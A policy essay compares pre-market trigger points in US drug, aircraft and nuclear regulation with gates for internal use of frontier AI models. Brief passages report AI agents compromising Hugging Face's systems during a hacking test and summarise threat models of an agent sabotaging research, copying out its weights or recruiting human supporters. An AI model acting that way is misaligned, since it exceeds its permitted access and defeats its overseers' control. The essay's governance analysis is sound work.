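# Pre-market trigger points in drug, aviation and nuclear regulation as models for AI

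## What a pre-market trigger point is, and how a model becomes usable inside its developer

US regulators check many products before anyone may sell them. For some dangerous technologies they also act earlier, while the company that made the product still has it. A drug company may not give an unapproved drug to the first volunteer in a trial until its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in effect. The builder of an aircraft of unapproved design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before the first flight, and the owner of a new reactor needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before loading the fuel. The first dose, the first flight and the fuel loading are pre-market trigger points, which are events that a developer may not let happen until it has met a stated condition. The condition usually comes from a law, though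 a company can also set one for itself.

Since 2025, AI governance researchers have asked whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, should also have a trigger point. Developers use these models internally for weeks or months before customers get access, and they do not release all of them.

A trigger point has five parts:

1. The event. The developer's staff, or an inspector, must be able to recognise it when it is about to happen, as they can with a first flight.
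2. The evidence that the developer must gather beforehand, and in most cases hand over.
3. The decision to go ahead, and the person or body with the authority to take it.
4. The limits that come with permission: how much of the thing, how many people, where, for how long.
5. The rule for later changes, which settles when the developer has to come back and ask again.

Approval for sale can have the same five parts, but it attaches to a later event, so the regulator knows more when it decides. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives pesticides as an example. A manufacturer must register a pesticide with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and needs a separate experimental use permit to test it before registration. The applicant submits results from appropriate earlier tests, covering the pesticide's effects on the target pest, on other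 plants, animals and insects near the site, and on the environment. If the safety data are inadequate, the EPA can refuse the permit, and the testing cannot start. If the EPA grants the permit, it sets the conditions of the test. The EPA must therefore decide whether the pesticide is safe enough to test before the tests have shown how it behaves in use.

The same agency's rules for new chemicals give one example of a rule for later changes. Lighter requirements apply to research on small quantities, no larger than the research reasonably needs. A manufacturer that exceeds those quantities, or uses the substance for another commercial purpose, must file the ordinary notice.

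The AI literature discusses the period before sale under the name "internal deployment", and writers disagree about what the term covers. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively", because a model can be on sale to the public and at the same time write training code or run safety tests inside the company. They go by the work instead: a model counts if it does tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operations. The wider reading suits a comparison with other industries better, since a model's work inside the company does not end on the day it goes on sale. Internal deployment therefore means, from here on, any use of a model by or within the company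 that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. (Whether the European Union's AI Act reaches such use is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).)

### From pre-training to release

Training begins with pre-training, in which software adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. The developer saves copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, or checkpoint, will run like a finished model when loaded onto suitable hardware, although a checkpoint from this early stage tends to continue a text and makes a poor assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company shared with selected partners in April 2026, describes "snapshots" taken at various points in training and parallel versions of the model, including a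 "helpful only" version without safeguards. So at any time before release, "the model" is a family of related models, some more dangerous than others.

The developer then trains the pre-trained model further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To attempt tasks that involve programming or operating a computer, the model has to run commands, usually inside a sealed-off environment called a sandbox. The model therefore acts on computers before the developer has finished making it, and a sandbox fault during training can matter as much as one in ordinary use.

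OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 suggests that the company sees this stage in much the same way. During a test of hacking skill, its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training runs for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. The paused work included some of the training of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said it had considered frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments its riskiest work.

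Most descriptions put evaluation next, but it overlaps with training because developers test checkpoints as they go. Testers can learn what a model can do only by running it, often with tools and sometimes with the safeguards off. Anthropic drew in part on the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations of Astra that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, a threshold in its own safety policy. It published that conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, almost four weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI reported that in later testing Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which the company began disclosing to the software's maintainers. A capability evaluation can therefore involve the model actually doing the dangerous thing being tested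 for, in a setting that the testers hope will contain it.

People then start to use the model for work, a stage Anthropic has described in unusual detail. Anthropic writes that it previously allowed internal use as soon as it judged a snapshot ready, based on tests run during training. Staff could then connect an early checkpoint to coding tools that let it act with little supervision. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that the company added a step. For 24 hours it kept the first deployable version out of those tools and let only a small group test it. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week's real requests from the company's own programmers. Research leadership reviewed the results and lifted the block, and the early version went into internal use on 24 February.

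This has several parts of a trigger point: an event (use in agentic tools, where the model takes actions itself), a body of evidence, a decision by named senior people, and a limit on access until they had decided. Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only in monitored internal use. One reason it gave is a problem for anyone designing such a gate. Limiting the model to a few people protects everyone else, but a few people cannot supply the variety of situations that thousands of ordinary tasks would. The model had also run many times before the review, during reinforcement learning and the tests made in the course of it.

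"Company-wide use" can mean many things. Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the whole company, for chosen teams and for a handful of leaders, and add that other AI systems may be among the users. Uses range from answering a query to completing part of a project to acting as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions. Permissions vary too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. The number of users is therefore a weak guide to risk, since ten researchers whose agents can launch training runs may pose more risk than a thousand employees using a chatbot.

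Anthropic's staff also used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, before training was over, and Anthropic changed the training at several points because of behaviour it had seen. A pharmaceutical company would be doing something similar if it kept altering a molecule while its own employees took it. Kwon and Casper expect this to be common because a company doesn't owe customers a stable version of an internal system, so it can keep adjusting it. They argue that rules borrowed from product markets rest on the assumption that development comes before deployment.

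Outsiders also get access gradually. Some outside pilot users had earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, after it had been available internally for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic then offered it to a limited number of partner organisations for defensive security work and decided against general release, so a rule that applied only at general release would not have covered it. Axios reported on 3 September, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), that OpenAI had opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. Six days before that launch, OpenAI had restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused over safety. Long internal use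 is not new. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

### What testing before release leaves out

AI companies' safety policies long focused on testing a model before its public release. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that this was inadequate. It said that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the consumer. Its examples were crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, though clinical trials fit less well, because a trial itself exposes people to a product before anyone sells it. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so while it is still inside the company.

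Theft is one way, since someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, and a test scheduled for the week before launch does little to stop them. METR pointed out that a company can end the danger from malicious customers by withdrawing a model from sale, and the danger from internal use by stopping that use. But the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights without strong security, even if nobody trains or runs the model again. OpenAI appears to take this risk seriously, as its *Safety overview* for Astra lists encryption of checkpoints among the measures protecting its internal development.

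Another concern is misuse by insiders. Employees might use a model for their own ends, ideological or practical, and a test that follows months of internal use comes too late to prevent it. METR's remaining concern was that an AI agent pursuing goals nobody intended could sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company's computers or try to win over human supporters. METR noted that this could happen even during training.

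In January 2025, METR based this argument on the nature of the technology and cited no incidents. The piece was more moderate than its title suggests, since METR thought testing before release was probably necessary and wanted companies to continue it. METR also asked for earlier testing, better forecasts of the next model's capabilities, secure storage of weights before a company builds anything more powerful, monitoring of internal use, and openness about how companies make these decisions. At a minimum, it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities "before widespread internal usage".

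That minimum comes later than the dangers it is meant to address. Theft becomes a risk with the first checkpoint worth stealing, insider misuse when the first few people get access, and the model's own actions can cause trouble from the first training run in which it has tools. METR's position is consistent because it covers these earlier stages by other means, chiefly security and monitoring. But anyone who wants a single trigger point for AI has to decide which of these dangers it is for, because an event early enough for one may be far too early to yield useful evidence about another.

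In April 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a report by Stix and colleagues. The accompanying summary, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), contrasts AI with chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation, where regulators strictly govern the handling and use of dangerous products before they reach the market, and even if they never do. According to the summary, internal AI use lacked robust governance. The report's evidence supports a slightly narrower claim. Stix and colleagues looked at seven fields and then concentrated on cases in which early use was both possible and already subject to oversight. These cases prove that governments can regulate before sale, and have done so for decades, but they cannot show how often governments leave early use unregulated. The report also did not propose copying the permits it described. It recommended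 company-led measures, such as evaluations before internal use and a board to approve it, and left government intervention for later work. Since then several laws have begun to address internal use in part.

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors chose trigger points that happen once, at a known time, before any sale. A frontier model goes through checkpoints, training runs, tests and use by progressively larger groups between pre-training and release, and many of these stages overlap. Which moment, if any, corresponds to the first dose, the first flight or the loading of fuel? If there is one, how much of the rest of a trigger point (the evidence, the decision, the limits and the rule for later changes) could a regulator or a company attach to it?

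## Drugs: permission before the first human dose

The American rule about first human doses grew out of a rule about shipping. Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 bars anyone from sending a new drug from one state to another until the FDA has approved it. But the FDA wants results from human trials before it approves a drug, and a company can seldom run those trials without sending the drug across a state line. The same section therefore allows the FDA to exempt drugs that qualified experts will use only for research. To claim the exemption, the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial) files an investigational new drug application, or IND.

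Until 1962 sponsors could use the exemption to supply an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational" use without telling the FDA. While waiting for approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, an American firm gave tablets to more than a thousand doctors, who passed them on to some 20,000 patients. Some of the patients were pregnant, and a number of them gave birth to children with malformed limbs, although the drug never went on sale in the United States. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and under the regulations that followed, sponsors had to file with the FDA before they tested a new drug on people.

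### Work that needs no IND

A company usually works on a drug for years before it files an IND. It doesn't need one to make thousands of compounds and test them on cells and animals. Section 312.160 of the FDA's regulations also lets it send an unapproved compound to outside laboratories for such tests. The label must warn that the drug is for laboratory animals or test-tube work and is not for human use. The shipper must take care to check that the recipient does this kind of research, and must keep records of each shipment for two years.

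Other rules apply at this stage. Animal safety studies that will support an application must follow the FDA's standards for good laboratory practice, which require a written plan, a quality unit independent of the people running the study, and records that let an inspector reconstruct the study. The Animal Welfare Act protects dogs, monkeys and rabbits, but not the purpose-bred rats and mice that laboratories use most. Anyone working with a controlled substance such as an opioid needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration. These rules protect animals, guard against theft and keep the data reliable, but the FDA does not have to decide whether a drug is safe enough for people until someone proposes to give it to them.

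A sponsor can also study a marketed drug in humans without an IND if the sponsor is not seeking a new approved use or advertising claim, and if the dose, route and patients do not significantly raise the risk. An ethics board must still approve the study.

### The application and the thirty-day clock

An IND runs from a few hundred to a few thousand pages, according to *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) by IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster drug trials. The four main parts of an IND are administrative information; laboratory and animal study results; chemistry, manufacturing and controls, which cover how the company makes the drug and checks its purity; and the trial plan, called the protocol, with material for the doctors who will run the trial.

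Part 312 of the FDA's regulations requires the sponsor to show why it has concluded that the proposed trial is "reasonably safe" to conduct. The sponsor must also identify the people who reached that conclusion from the animal data and give their qualifications. The amount of animal testing needed depends on the trial, so a trial of a single small dose needs less than a trial with six months of daily treatment. The sponsor does not have to prove that the drug works. At this stage the FDA looks mainly at safety, as its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), confirms in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for reforming early trials.

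The FDA does not approve an IND, although the phrase "an FDA for AI" suggests an agency that grants approvals. Under Section 312.40, reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, an IND goes into effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency notifies the sponsor of a clinical hold. The FDA can also tell the sponsor earlier that the trial may begin. Until the IND is in effect, no investigator (the doctor running the trial) may give the drug to a human subject. The same thirty-day wait applies to sending the drug to the investigators.

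This default prevents the agency from blocking a trial through inaction. But a flaw that reviewers miss in the thirty days will not stop the first dose, so the protection depends on having enough competent reviewers. *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), published by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, records concern about a cut of roughly 20 per cent in the agency's workforce.

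A clinical hold prevents a trial from starting when the FDA's review period ends. The FDA can impose one before a first trial if the subjects would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are not qualified, if the information prepared for them is misleading or incomplete, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks. The last ground matters because it keeps the burden of evidence on the sponsor, even though the FDA has to act by a deadline. The FDA needs to show only that the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risks, not that the drug is dangerous.

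The FDA can also place a hold on a trial that has already begun. The sponsor then cannot enrol new subjects, and those already taking the drug must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has thirty days to reply, but its silence no longer counts as permission, and the trial cannot resume until the agency agrees.

Besides the FDA's consent, a sponsor needs approval of the protocol from an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee of at least five people. Its members must include someone whose main interests are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. The IRB weighs the risks against the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge, and checks that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. It can approve the protocol, demand changes or reject it, and it must review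 an ongoing trial at least once a year. An IRB cannot lift an FDA hold, and a sponsor cannot proceed without IRB approval even if the FDA raises no objection. Volunteers then decide whether to take part.

### Limits, changes and bad news

Permission covers a particular trial, whose protocol sets out the number of subjects, the doses and the monitoring. Sponsors usually proceed in three phases. Phase 1 is the first use in humans, typically in 20 to 80 closely observed healthy volunteers or patients, to identify side effects and learn how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares benefits and risks in several hundred to several thousand patients.

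Few drugs get through all three phases. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reproduces estimates for 2014 to 2021 in which 63 per cent of drugs moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 31 per cent from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 58 per cent from Phase 3 to an application for approval. At these rates, about 11 in 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach an application. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would therefore not cover most of the drugs that companies test in people.

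What a sponsor must file depends on the change. A Phase 1 protocol can include a plan for raising the dose in steps, and the sponsor does not have to file an amendment for each step that follows the plan. To go beyond the planned dose, lengthen the exposure or add many more subjects, it must file a protocol amendment. The change can take effect once the FDA has received the amendment and the IRB has approved it, with no new thirty-day wait. A sponsor facing an immediate hazard can act first and notify the FDA and IRB afterwards. Sponsors report new animal results or manufacturing changes to the FDA in an information amendment. A chemically different active ingredient generally needs a new IND.

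Sponsors still complain about amendments. IFP describes a cycle in which the sponsor files the change, waits for the FDA's feedback and gets approval from the IRB at every site, which can take months. The regulation does not require sponsors to wait for feedback, and HHS acknowledges that they often hesitate when they are free to proceed. The FDA plans to give them an online tracker that shows when its reviewers have read an amendment and intend no action.

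Investigators must report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately. If an event is serious and unexpected, and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and every investigator using the drug. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days. The sponsor must also report laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to humans, so a result in rats can interrupt a trial in people. A sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the trials within five working days.

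### Working out the first dose

The sponsor must choose a first dose before any person has taken the drug. Body surface area is a better guide than weight alone, since small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do. The FDA's 2005 guidance on starting doses for healthy volunteers gives each species a conversion factor, which is its weight in kilograms divided by its surface area in square metres. The factor is 6 for a rat, 12 for common laboratory monkeys, 20 for a dog and 37 for an adult human.

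Suppose that 50 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) is the highest dose that did rats no significant harm. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Convert the rat dose to its human equivalent: 50 × 6/37 = 8.1 mg/kg.
2. Do the same for the other species tested, and normally keep the lowest result.
3. Divide by a safety factor of at least 10: 8.1 / 10 = 0.81 mg/kg.
4. Multiply by body weight. For a person of 60 kg the maximum starting dose is about 49 mg.

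Copying the rats' dose per kilogram would have meant giving that person 3,000 mg. If dogs had tolerated only 10 mg/kg, the second step would have changed the result, because 10 × 20/37 is 5.4 mg/kg, and the starting dose would have fallen to about 32 mg.

The factor of 10 allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals, and for harms, such as headaches, that animals cannot report. The guidance calls for a larger factor when, for example, the animals suffered irreversible damage or a small increase in dose made the harm much worse. It also advises sponsors to compare the result with the dose likely to have any biological effect, and to consider starting lower if the two are far apart. A trial in London the following year showed the importance of that comparison.

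TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor on their surface called CD28. Its developer, the small German company TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg without serious harm. Scaling by body surface area converts this to 16 mg/kg in humans, and dividing by the usual safety factor of 10 allows a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, one-sixteenth of that. The British medicines regulator authorised the trial and an ethics committee approved it.

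On 13 March 2006, staff at a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital gave the antibody to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. They started a new infusion roughly every ten minutes, which left no time to see how one man reacted before they dosed the next. Within about 90 minutes, the men who had received the antibody were falling ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins, known as a cytokine storm, and all six went into intensive care with failing organs. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

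The British regulator's investigation found no contamination or dosing error that could explain the reaction, and concluded that the likely cause was an unpredicted effect of the drug itself. Researchers later suggested that the monkey studies had not predicted the reaction because a class of T cells that carries CD28 in humans lacks it in that species. Studying more monkeys, or giving them higher doses, would not have revealed the danger. The safety factor could not help either, because it reduces a dose calculated from animals in which the drug does not act as it does in people.

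The British government appointed a group of experts, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, to draw lessons from the TGN1412 trial. The group estimated that the first dose would have occupied about 90 per cent of the CD28 receptors, which is very high for a drug meant to stimulate the immune system. It recommended that developers of higher-risk drugs work out a second figure, the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), which is the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans. They can estimate it from tests on human cells and from how strongly the drug binds to its target. Where the two methods give different doses, the group said developers should start from the lower one. For TGN1412, a dose chosen to occupy a tenth of the receptors would have been roughly a hundred times smaller. The group also recommended dosing one volunteer first and watching that person before dosing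 anyone else.

European regulators put both ideas into guidelines in 2007. They revised these in 2017, after a volunteer died in a Phase 1 trial in Rennes, France, and others suffered neurological injuries. The harm appeared only after repeated doses, and the revised text covers dose increases during a trial in more detail. In June 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using mathematical models of the drug and the disease to estimate a MABEL dose. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes this as part of a move away from starting doses based on animal toxicology.

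TeGenero had permission, animal data and a dose far below the limit set by the standard calculation. Only six people were harmed because the trial was small, and a longer gap between volunteers might have reduced that to one. Limits on trial size and dose timing protect people even when the evidence is wrong in a way nobody suspects, so they deserve as much attention as the safety data.

### Where the time goes

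Critics of the American system mostly accept the thirty-day review but object to the delays before and after it. Before filing, a sponsor can ask the FDA for a meeting to discuss what the IND should contain. HHS reports an average of 380 days between that request and the filing. Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can then add as much as 13 months before the first patient enrols.

IFP estimates that clearing all the hurdles before a Phase 1 trial takes 18 to 24 months. This includes the ethics review and hospital contracts, though many people quote it as the time it takes to prepare an IND. The estimate is rough because little information is public and IFP relied largely on interviews with executives and investors. Its own sample timeline, which starts when a company picks its candidate drug, comes to about 26.5 months. On either figure, the legal waiting period is a small part of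 the delay.

Some of the rest is unavoidable, since animals need time to show side effects and a factory needs time to make a clean batch. HHS attributes the wide spread around its average to the variety of drugs and sponsors. But sponsors also do work that the FDA does not require. Karim Mikhail, head of the FDA's centre for biological products, explains in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies unsure of the requirements submit too much data because they fear a clinical hold. IFP notes that the FDA does not formally require sponsors to validate laboratory tests for a new biological drug before a first trial, yet many do, and validating a single potency test can take six months to a year.

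HHS concedes that the FDA has not clearly communicated what it requires for first trials. The review deadline limits how long the FDA can take to read an application, but not how long a cautious company spends preparing one. A regulator could therefore set a very short review period and still cause a long delay by leaving developers to guess what evidence will satisfy it.

### Australia's notification scheme

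In Australia, most sponsors of early trials do not need permission from the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. They notify it with a short form under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, and it does not review the study data beforehand. Instead, a human research ethics committee reviews the ethics and the science, including the animal results, the reasoning behind the dose and the manufacturing. According to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026), dosing can begin within five to six weeks. HHS estimates under 70 days from the final protocol.

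Australia has therefore kept the first human dose as the trigger point, but a committee, instead of a national agency, examines the evidence and decides whether to approve the trial. The Reagan-Udall Foundation points out that the regulator can defer to these committees because they have the staff to review the science as well as the ethics. An American IRB that relies on the FDA to check the toxicology could not take over this work without similar expertise. Australia also has a separate approval scheme, in which the regulator evaluates the data itself, and requires it for some of the highest-risk biological products.

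IFP attributes much of Australia's speed to lighter manufacturing paperwork, which it estimates saves six to nine months. Hospitals use a standard contract, and sponsors amending a protocol normally deal only with the ethics committee. A 43.5 per cent tax rebate for small companies, which is unrelated to safety review, also helps to attract trials.

IFP argues that Australia's system has not made trials less safe for volunteers, citing more than 18,000 trials there since 2006 with no evidence of worse outcomes. The claim is plausible, but the number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which gives the same total for 2006 to 2020, notes that early-stage trials grew from 9 to 40 per cent of all trials over that period, so well under half of the 18,000 were early-stage. Disasters in first trials are also so rare that a country could run thousands without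 one and still have a somewhat weaker system. The record does show that careful committees can oversee a large programme of early trials without advance review by a national regulator.

### The American reforms of 2026

American policymakers want some of this speed, largely because early trials have been moving abroad. China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021. On 22 June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a multi-agency programme. As part of this, the FDA has published what manufacturing data a first trial needs and what can wait, and has opened a telephone line for questions. It is also preparing to accept fewer animal studies where they add little. HHS believes that requiring only what suits a trial's phase and risk could save sponsors 6 to 12 months, but it is promoting the change, and nobody has yet measured the result.

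The most ambitious piece is the Expedited IND Pilot. The FDA (2026) announced its final design on 15 September. Each participating sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research company, which advises on the animal studies, the manufacturing and the trial plan. The sponsor can send the FDA each part as it finishes and get comments along the way, but Mikhail explains that the thirty-day clock starts only when the last part arrives. Luke Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* (2026), writes that the FDA expects the ethics board to review the trial alongside the agency, whereas most boards now wait until the FDA has finished.

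The pilot does not change the trigger point. The National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* (2026) notes that the legal standards for an IND have not changed and that the FDA can still impose a hold. The institutions only advise, but their influence could grow, since the FDA has raised the possibility of formally accrediting those that show good judgement. Ropes & Gray, writing about the proposal in July, questioned how much time it would save, because a sponsor must first find an institution, pay it and work through its comments.

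Sponsors had until 30 October 2026 to apply to the FDA's expedited IND pilot. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* reports that the agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions by 18 December. In late October, according to Nguyen, the FDA had not yet decided how to measure the pilot's success. There will be no evidence by the end of 2026 on whether the pilot works, because these drugs still have to go through animal studies, manufacturing and the thirty-day wait.

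A notification pathway on the Australian model would change the law's default far more, but it is still only a proposal. A survey by the law firm Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), lists the main versions. In February Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, suggested a pilot for low-risk Phase 1 studies. In May Representative Jake Auchincloss circulated a draft bill under which pre-certified outside organisations would oversee some first trials. A House committee report encouraged the FDA to test an Australian-style system. The roundtable behind the Reagan-Udall Foundation's report, which the biotechnology industry's trade association paid for, also recommended a notification pathway.

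The FDA separately asked Congress in its April budget request for an optional, faster IND route for certain Phase 1 trials. Ropes & Gray warns that this proposal and the pilot are markedly different, though both are called "expedited IND". Auchincloss and a Republican colleague, Morgan Griffith, have since planned a Faster Clinical Trials Act. It would fund networks of trial sites and address the common reasons for clinical holds, according to CNBC reporting cited in UA.News' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to speed up clinical trials*. Griffith does not expect the House to consider the bill before 2027.

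## Aircraft: the experimental certificate before the first flight

A drug sponsor may start a trial if the FDA stays silent for thirty days. Aircraft builders have no such default. Federal law forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in effect, so a new aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA, or someone acting for it, issues one. (The armed forces authorise their own prototypes.)

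Before the first flight, the builder needs very little permission. Engineers can design the aircraft, bend a wing in a rig until it breaks, run the engines and connect the flight controls to a simulator, often for years, without an airworthiness certificate. The law requires one for the first flight because the aircraft can then fall on people outside the project.

The FAA issues a standard airworthiness certificate only to an aircraft whose design it has approved with a type certificate, and it won't approve a design without flight tests. An experimental certificate allows those tests to be flown before the design is approved, much as an IND allows clinical trials of an unapproved drug. Each certificate covers a single aircraft, so a company with five prototypes needs five certificates.

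### What the applicant has to tell the FAA

The permitted purposes are in section 21.191 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online in eCFR's *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*. Four of them matter most to manufacturers:

- research and development, which covers trying out new designs, equipment, operating techniques or uses;
- showing compliance, meaning flights to prove that the aircraft meets the airworthiness rules;
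- training the applicant's own flight crews;
- market surveys, including sales demonstrations and training for customers' crews.

The others are for air shows, air races, and home-built and kit aircraft.

As of 8 July 2026, section 21.193 required applicants for an experimental certificate to state the purpose and supply enough data, such as photographs, to identify the aircraft. For an experiment, they also had to estimate the time or number of flights needed, name the areas the aircraft would fly over, and usually attach drawings or photographs showing it from three sides. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA could demand any further information it found necessary "to safeguard the general public".

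This list is very short compared with an IND of several hundred pages. It doesn't mention ground test results or any estimate of the probability of a crash, though an inspector can ask for such information. The words "general public" partly explain this. The FAA protects people on the ground mainly by controlling where the aircraft flies, and leaves the test crew's safety largely to the company.

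### Where the aircraft may fly, and who may be on board

eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas* allows flight testing only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Section 91.319 also requires the pilot of an experimental aircraft to stay inside an area that the FAA assigns until flights there have shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre planned for it, and that it has no hazardous characteristics.

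Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the pilot must fly by day and in good visibility. The pilot must also tell everyone on board, and the control tower at any airport that has one, that the aircraft is experimental. Nobody may use the aircraft for a purpose the certificate does not cover.

The FAA can set additional limits for a particular aircraft. The law firm Shackelford says these limits vary by purpose and are part of the certificate, so breaking one can have consequences for the pilot, the owner and the certificate.

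These limits suit aircraft because the damage from a crash is confined to where it happens. Stix and colleagues reviewed experimental aircraft among other fields, but gave more attention to pathogens, chemicals and pesticides because they judged those closer to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

A manufacturer can begin showing an aircraft to customers well before the FAA approves the design. To get a market-survey certificate, the manufacturer must have an inspection and maintenance programme and show that the aircraft has flown for at least 50 hours, whereas a full test programme can run to thousands. An altered version of a type-certificated aircraft needs only five hours, and the FAA may accept fewer if the applicant justifies it. A customer's pilot may therefore train in an aircraft a year or more before the FAA approves its design, although the manufacturer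 can't sell seats on it.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 24 July 2025 the FAA published a rule on aircraft without standard certificates, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), known as MOSAIC. Most of it concerns light sport aircraft, but it also changes the terms for prototypes. The FAA describes its approach as a "safety continuum", in which certification becomes more rigorous as the public's exposure to risk grows. On that reasoning, an aircraft flying over an empty desert with a small crew can be approved on a less detailed application than one carrying paying passengers over cities.

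An experimental certificate for research, showing compliance, crew training or market surveys now lasts three years, unless the FAA sets a shorter period. It lasted one year under the older text, which survives in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*. The longer term saves paperwork, but it also removes two occasions when a company had to go back to the FAA during a long test programme.

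Section 91.319 used to let the FAA authorise only takeoffs and landings over densely populated areas, which some manufacturers need because their factory airfields are near cities. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*, the agency may now let certain experimental aircraft fly over these areas in all phases of flight. Flights over them are still banned by default, and the FAA must write any exception into the aircraft's operating limits. Protection for people below therefore depends more than before on how freely the agency grants exceptions.

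The ban on paid carriage has also loosened slightly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) prohibited anyone from carrying people or property in an experimental aircraft "for compensation or hire", with no exception in that clause. Congress later allowed an exception for "space support" flights, such as those by a launch system's carrier aircraft, and the 2025 rule added it to the regulations.

The rule took effect in two stages, on 22 October 2025 and 24 July 2026, and the changes to operating limits came in the second. The 50-hour and five-hour minimums were still in place on 14 August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 21.195 Experimental airworthiness certificates*. Section 21.193 has since been retitled "Application for special airworthiness certificates issued for experimental purposes", as shown in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 21*.

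### Who inspects

FAA inspectors can examine a prototype and issue its certificate, but Congress also allows the agency to delegate this work. One kind of delegate is a private individual, often a retired inspector or experienced engineer, whom the FAA authorises and the applicant pays. Earlier FAA instructions for home-built aircraft told the inspector or delegate to go through each operating limit with the applicant to make sure the applicant understood it.

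Large manufacturers usually have a different arrangement, called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which the FAA authorises a unit inside the company to carry out a list of tasks on its behalf. The unit's staff are company employees, but when doing these tasks they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as an FAA employee would. The tasks vary by authorisation and can include checking that a part matches its drawings, finding that a design meets a particular rule, and issuing airworthiness certificates, including experimental ones. The FAA supervises the unit and can keep any task for itself. A certificate described as issued by the FAA may therefore have been signed by a company employee under FAA authority.

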